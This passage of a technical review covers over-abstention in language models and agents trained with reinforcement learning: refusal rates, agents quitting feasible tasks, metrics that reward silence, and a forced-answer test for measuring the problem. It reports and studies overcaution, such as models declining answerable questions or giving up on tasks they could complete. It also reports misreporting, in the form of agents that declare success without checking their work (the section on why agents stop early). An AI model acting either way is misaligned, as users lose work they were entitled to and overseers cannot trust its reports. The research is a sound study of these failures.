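Reinforcement learning without unanswerable problems made the models less likely to refuse. On one set of unanswerable word problems, the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones reversed this for three of the four models. The table compares training with 0% and 10% unanswerable problems. Its accuracy figures are simple averages over five sets of solvable problems.

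| Model | Unanswerable problems refused, 0% → 10% | Accuracy on solvable problems, 0% → 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

Refusal also carried over to a set of unanswerable factual questions, where Qwen2.5-7B went from refusing 1% to refusing 94%.

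The loss of two to four points on solvable problems may have causes other than giving up. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 2.2 points although it still refused almost nothing on the unanswerable test, and nearly all of its loss came from a set of only 40 problems. The replacements also left fewer solvable problems to learn from. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy but not how often the models said "I don't know" to solvable problems, so the size of any over-abstention is unknown.

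Larger shares of unanswerable problems generally reduced accuracy more. With half the problems unanswerable (f = 0.5), average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. At that share, refusing everything earns at least as much reward as attempting everything, whatever the model's ability. The models still kept solving problems, because they could often tell from the text which ones were solvable. Comparing the rewards for refusing and attempting everything can therefore reveal a risk of collapse but can't predict whether it will happen.

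Labeling errors can cause over-abstention. If a problem altered to be unanswerable still has an answer, the reward trains the model to decline a question it might solve. Shi and colleagues checked a sample of the altered problems and judged only 87% of the alterations correct.

### Computer-use agents that can report failure

Yang and colleagues trained computer-use agents with reinforcement learning on automatically generated tasks, including some impossible ones for which the right response was "FAIL". Another model judged success from screenshots, and the reward was binary.

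For UI-TARS-7B, success on the possible OSWorld tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%. The overall scores imply that its success on the 30 impossible tasks fell from roughly 90% to 70%, so this training made the agent less likely to give up. Yang and colleagues suggest that the judge sometimes rewarded failed attempts, which could make an agent overconfident. The initial 90% may also mean that the original agent declared failure too readily on possible tasks, but the paper doesn't report how often it did.

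In tests on three everyday applications, the agent trained without the impossible tasks succeeded on 24.2% of possible tasks and 22.1% of impossible ones. The agent trained with them succeeded on 25.4% and 41.3%, respectively. Learning to report failure thus did not visibly reduce success on possible tasks, although the 1.2-point difference is too small to count as a gain.

*OS-Helix* (2026) shows how the "impossible" label can become wrong. Some benchmark tasks are impossible for an agent that can only click, but the *OS-Helix* agent can also write code. If it completes one of these tasks with code, the benchmark may still mark it wrong because only a report of failure counts as correct. Training on that score would teach the agent to give up on tasks it can do.

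A prompt alone can produce the same error. In *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of tasks on websites, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible, mainly because the prompt included an instruction on how to respond to impossible tasks. Removing the instruction improved performance on feasible tasks and brought overall success to 14.41%, while GPT-4 still recognized 44.44% of the impossible ones. This is early evidence of premature giving up, but it doesn't show that a penalty causes it.

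More recent models often make the opposite error and continue with tasks they can't complete. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed necessary tools from 1,036 tasks and told nine models to stop if a task had become infeasible. The average rate at which models continued anyway ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Runs that continued and failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped.

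However, a low rate of continuing isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B continued least often on infeasible tasks, but they also completed the fewest of the original tasks (51.1% and 50.1%, compared with 56.5% to 59.6% for the other models). Either stopping too readily or weaker tool use could explain both results. Knowing how often models stopped on feasible tasks would help separate these explanations, but the study's main measures don't include this.

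### Why agents stop early

None of these agent studies varied a wrong-answer penalty, so they can't show that such a penalty made an agent quit. The closest evidence comes from Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, where the abstentions of a model penalized for wrong answers often mentioned time or effort. But that model received an even larger penalty for exceeding the token limit, so the wrong-answer penalty and the length limit acted together.

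Length penalties can also harm agents by making them rush rather than give up. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained agents to find security weaknesses in Linux systems and compared rewards with and without a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. After 1,000 training steps, the bonus lowered the success rate on new systems from 83% to 75% with one reward and from 87% to 79% with another, though each figure comes from only 100 runs. The agents had learned to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence.

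A model can also give up when it has almost no chance of earning a reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a code-editing model whose outputs shrank to about four tokens under a binary reward, and interprets this as the model giving up on a task it couldn't do. That explanation is incomplete, because when every response in a group scores 0, the reward doesn't favor short outputs. The case still shows that something resembling an abstention collapse can occur without a wrong-answer penalty.

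Other runs end early without the agent deciding to give up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the surrounding software ended nearly half of the runs in one set of failures. Limits on steps or context length can cut off an agent that would have continued. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes "premature completion", in which an agent declares success without checking its work. This is a wrong answer, so a penalty for errors should discourage it.

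*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a related problem by restarting agents from points where the task was still unfinished. The agents stopped without adequate support in 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller and in none of 66 when they had to supply evidence before stopping. This fix changed the stopping rules, not the model's training.

Even when an agent plainly abandons a task, the cause can be unclear. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max ended a research task after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had proposed a hypothesis but run no experiment, and it wrote that it was ready for the next instruction. It may have treated the end of a stage as the end of its turn, which works better in conversation than in independent work.

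To isolate the effect of the wrong-answer penalty, a developer could train copies of one agent with λ = 0 and λ = 1, keeping the tasks, per-step penalty, context limit and prompt the same. The developer could then resume the abandoned runs without the option to quit, to see how many the agent could have finished.

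## Measuring over-abstention

Most metrics that developers watch during training improve when a model stops answering. To detect over-abstention, developers also need to know which declined questions the model could have answered.

### Why common measures miss the problem

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It always gets 10 of them right, gets 40 right 87.5% of the time and gets the other 50 right 10% of the time. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 3, the break-even confidence is 75%, so the model should answer the first 50 questions and decline the rest. These are the expected results of four policies:

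| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Selective accuracy | Mean score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 50% | 50% | −1.00 |
| The 50 worth answering | 50% | 5% | 90% | +0.30 |
| Only the 10 it always gets right | 10% | 0% | 100% | +0.10 |
| None | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 |

A model that answers only 10 questions has a lower error rate and a higher selective accuracy than a model that answers all 50 worth answering. The mean score ranks the policies correctly, but a developer sees scores only for the policies that training reaches. If a model goes from answering every question to answering none during training, its mean score rises from −1 to 0.

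Che and colleagues analyzed the kind of collapse in which losses on hard questions teach a model to decline easy ones too. They prove that mean reward then rises toward zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. The reward curve looks like ordinary learning, with fast gains at first and slower ones later. Developers can distinguish collapse from ordinary learning by plotting coverage alongside reward.

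A model with low coverage isn't necessarily over-abstaining. The medical model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 5 answered only 7% of questions, but most of its abstentions were probably correct at that penalty.

### What the Rely score rewards

The reliability score that Gao and colleagues use to rank KARL against other methods is called Rely. If T, U and F are the shares of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, then

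Rely = (1 − U)(1 − F) + U · T

For Llama trained on Natural Questions with the fixed +1/0/−1 reward, T is 34.9%, U is 53.6% and F is 11.5%, so

0.464 × 0.885 + 0.536 × 0.349 ≈ 0.60

A model that declines every question scores 0 on Rely, so the metric detects complete abstention. But a model that answers every question wrongly also scores 0. With an explicit penalty of λ for each wrong answer, the model that always declines would still score 0, and the one that is always wrong would score −λ.

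Rely also changes its break-even confidence as the model abstains more. In its simplified form, the score is T + U(1 − U). Declining one more question, on which the model has a chance p of being right, then raises the score only if

p < 1 − 2U

The break-even confidence is therefore 1 − 2U, which corresponds to a penalty of (1 − 2U)/(2U):

| Share of questions already declined | Break-even confidence under Rely | Equivalent λ |
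|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 9 |
| 10% | 80% | 4 |
| 25% | 50% | 1 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

Rely can therefore reward blind guessing. Suppose two models cannot answer any of the questions correctly. The first guesses wrongly on half of them and declines the rest, while the second declines them all. The first model's Rely score is 0.25, which is higher than the second's. At λ = 1, the first would score −0.5 and the second 0.

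Gao and colleagues take the formula from earlier work and don't derive it from how abstentions affect users. A falling break-even point could make sense if each further abstention annoys users more than the one before. A developer who cares about coverage could instead state λ and a minimum coverage separately, which makes both choices visible.

### A forced-answer procedure

A forced-answer test measures over-abstention directly:

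1. Choose λ and calculate the break-even confidence, λ/(1+λ).
2. Sample several responses to each question with abstention allowed, and record how often the model declines.
3. Remove the option to abstain from the declined questions, sample many new answers and grade them.
4. Count the questions on which the model's success rate is reliably above break-even.
5. Report that count together with coverage at each level of difficulty, then repeat the test on data unlike the training questions.

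The test set should leave out safety refusals and questions with no correct answer. The developer should also force answers to some questions that the model chose to answer. If accuracy on those changes, removing the option to abstain has affected the model's performance, so the results for the declined questions are less reliable.

The number of attempts needed in step 3 depends on the penalty. Che and colleagues sampled 256 forced answers per question and counted a question as answerable only if a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate was above break-even. If all n attempts are correct, this bound equals

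0.05^(1/n)

The table gives the smallest number of attempts that could meet this standard, assuming the model makes no mistakes.

| λ | Break-even confidence | Correct attempts needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 75% | 11 |
| 9 | 90% | 29 |
| 100 | 99% | 299 |

At high penalties, a few correct answers are therefore weak evidence about whether an abstention was a mistake. Even at λ = 3, ten correct answers out of ten would not meet the standard.

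### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a developer uses λ = 3 and tests a model on 40 easy, 30 medium and 30 hard questions. The model answers 30 of the 100 and gets 28 right, so its selective accuracy is 93% and its mean score is 0.22. The developer then forces the model to answer each of the 70 declined questions 100 times. A question needs at least 83 correct answers to count as above break-even.

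| Difficulty | Questions | Answered | Coverage | Declined | Declined although above break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 60% | 16 | 14 |
| Medium | 30 | 6 | 20% | 24 | 8 |
| Hard | 30 | 0 | 0% | 30 | 0 |

The model over-abstained on 22 questions, or 31% of those it declined. If it gets the 14 easy ones right 95% of the time and the 8 medium ones right 85% of the time, answering them would earn an average of 0.8 points per easy question and 0.4 per medium question. Answering all 22 would add 14.4 points and raise the mean score from 0.22 to about 0.36.

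More generally, if the model declines a question with probability a and would answer it correctly with probability p, over-abstention on that question costs an average of

a · max(0, (1 + λ)p − λ)

This formula gives more weight to abstentions on questions that the model almost always gets right than to ones just above break-even.

An average over all the declined questions would have hidden the problem. Suppose that, when forced to answer the other declined questions, the model gets 60% of the easy ones right, 50% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones. Its accuracy on all 70 questions would then be 46%, well below the 75% break-even value. A developer who looked only at that average would conclude that the model had been right to decline.

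Mohamadi and colleagues ran a similar test, but with a different model giving the answers. They took the MATH problems that each penalized model declined at least half the time and measured how often the model trained at λ = 0 solved them. It was right on 34% of its attempts at the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model declined, 41% at the 200 for λ = 2 and 55% at the 321 for λ = 5. All three figures are below break-even and far below the model's 88.5% accuracy on the full set, so the penalized models had clearly declined harder problems. Because these figures are averages, many of the declined problems could still have been worth answering. The test also assumes that the penalized models kept the same ability as the λ = 0 model. Forcing them to answer would have checked this.

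### Coverage on unfamiliar data

A model's abstention rate can look acceptable on one new dataset and excessive on another. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with the fixed +1/0/−1 reward, then tested it on reasoning problems. The trained model declined to answer 3.0% of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K and 15.6% of the problems in BIG-Bench Hard. On BIG-Bench Hard, the original model declined 5.8% when given a prompt that allowed abstention.

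The extra abstentions on BIG-Bench Hard replaced 6.0 percentage points of correct answers and 3.8 points of wrong ones. The original model had therefore answered about 61% of these questions correctly, above the 50% break-even value for λ = 1. A developer who tested only on GSM8K would have missed this over-abstention.

Coverage can also rise on new material. Mohamadi and colleagues trained on MedMCQA, whose validation questions have a median length of 11 words, and tested on MedQA, whose patient descriptions have a median length of 114 words. The λ = 1 model answered 54% of the MedMCQA questions and 76% of the MedQA questions. Its selective accuracy was similar on both (59% and 57%) and above break-even, so these totals are no evidence that it answered too many MedQA questions.

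Summary statistics can also hide partial over-abstention within one dataset. When Che and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B with a wrong-answer penalty, the median probability of answering an easy question fell to about 0.0001 by step 10, stayed near that level for roughly 6,000 steps and later returned to 1.0, but the mean recovered only to 0.65. The model was still declining about a third of the time on average, mostly on a minority of the questions.

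### Released models told of a penalty

Direct tests of released models have mostly found too little abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on arithmetic (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The prompts allowed "I don't know" and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a wrong answer. A control prompt stated no penalty.

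The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. On MedQA, none of them abstained even once in about 70,000 responses, although they got between 6 and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a model with 6% errors would average about −5 points per question, so declining everything would have been far better. (A figure caption puts every model below zero on MedQA from λ = 5 upward, but a model with 6% errors would still average +0.64 at that penalty.)

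Models abstained more on the harder science questions in GPQA. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of them without a penalty and 20.8% at λ = 100, while DeepSeek-Chat went from 1.6% to 10.9%. The rates at λ = 100 were still much too low, because answering under that penalty is only worthwhile with 99% confidence, and no model got more than about three quarters of the questions right.

The prompt's instruction to "provide an answer" that maximizes the expected reward may have discouraged models from declining. But on one arithmetic problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 described the question as ambiguous in its reasoning and identified "I don't know" as the safest response, then gave a wrong number.

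A second case shows why a single abstention is hard to judge. DeepSeek-R1 had to count a family's kittens, with 7 adopted, three times as many from one cat, and 12 from another. The sum is 40, but the model treated the wording as possibly ambiguous and declined because a wrong answer would cost 25 points. The break-even confidence at that penalty is about 96%, so declining was over-abstention only if the model would have answered 40 more often than that. Testing this would take at least 77 correct attempts in a row.

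All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results don't establish how current models respond to a stated penalty. They do show that a model can answer almost every question even when it has the option to abstain and has been told the penalty for an error.

### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also tested released models, running 20 of them on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. *TIAR* later used the same benchmark. *AbstentionBench* mainly measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains.

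Recall varied from almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models did little better than smaller ones. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from. In a separate series of checkpoints, training with verifiable rewards also reduced abstention, as would be expected from a reward for correct answers alone.

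A model can achieve high recall by declining every question, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Precision was generally high, and they therefore focused on recall. This is some evidence that the tested models, including GPT-4o and o1, were not declining large numbers of answerable questions.

The precision of a model's abstentions depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Suppose a model declines 90% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. With equal numbers of each, its precision is 90%. With nine answerable questions for every unanswerable one, as might happen in ordinary use, its precision is 50%, although its behavior hasn't changed.

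As with the *TIAR* results, low precision can reflect justified abstentions on answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Forcing the model to answer all the answerable questions would separate these abstentions from real over-abstention.

Even recognizing an abstention introduces some error. *AbstentionBench* used a language model to classify responses, and the classifier was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample. Its 12% error rate is higher than the abstention rates of most models in Mohamadi and colleagues' test, so a study of rare abstentions would need a more accurate method.

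### Abstention on AA-Omniscience

More recent figures come from a benchmark of factual knowledge with a penalty for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models had no search tools, and the prompt told them to answer only if confident. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

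100 × (correct − wrong) / (all questions)

This is the average score at λ = 1, multiplied by 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

No released model came close to doing that. One model attempted 42% of the questions, and every other model attempted at least 65%. Che and colleagues still read the negative scores as a warning for training. If a model with a sharp confidence threshold loses points on average, a reward with that penalty would initially push it toward abstaining.

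Scores have since risen considerably. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33 in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra first with 44 in September. In its newest results, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 scored 43 in the September list, so differences of a few points between lists don't necessarily mean that models have improved.

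The index and the share of correct answers together give the share of wrong answers. The remaining responses are abstentions and partly correct answers, and their share is an upper limit on over-abstention, because every over-abstention is also an abstention. The table gives approximate values calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Results from | Index | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
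|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | −6 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | −10 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 5 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Newest list | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

GPT-5.5 over-abstained on at most about 6% of these questions, and Fable 5.1 on at most about 10%. Both gave more wrong answers than abstentions, so they could gain more on this index by declining questions they get wrong than by answering questions they decline.

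The limit is too loose to show whether Claude 4.5 Haiku over-abstained, because it left far more questions unanswered. However, no model in the November test answered more than 39% of questions correctly. Even if Haiku could have matched that score by answering everything, it would have added only 23 points of correct answers, or about 37% of the questions it declined or answered partly. Declining was therefore the better choice on average at λ = 1, though Haiku may still have declined individual questions that it knew well.

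A second measure on the same benchmark, the hallucination rate, flatters silence. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right:

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

A model that declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0%. The lowest rate in the September list was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It declined or partly answered about 99% of the questions it failed to get right. This could be because it accurately identifies the questions it can't answer or because it declines nearly everything, and only coverage and a forced-answer test could distinguish the two.

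The benchmark's prompt also makes it unclear how much abstention is excessive. It describes abstaining as better than being wrong but doesn't specify a penalty, while the index applies λ = 1. A model that interprets the instruction as requiring 90% confidence would decline some questions where answering would raise its expected score on the index, though declining might be the right decision under the payoffs it inferred.

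### Caution, ignorance and training

The SimpleQA comparison in *Nature* is the closest thing to a forced-answer test of a released model that abstains often. It suggested that GPT-5-mini's abstentions were justified as a group at λ = 1, but it couldn't identify individual questions the model should have answered.

If a question-by-question test found over-abstention in a released model, the cause would still be uncertain. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the reward functions used to train frontier reasoning models are not documented. The cause could be a wrong-answer penalty, fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know", safety training or an instruction in the prompt. The developer could test these explanations by training versions of the model with and without the penalty, while outside researchers can usually vary only the prompt.
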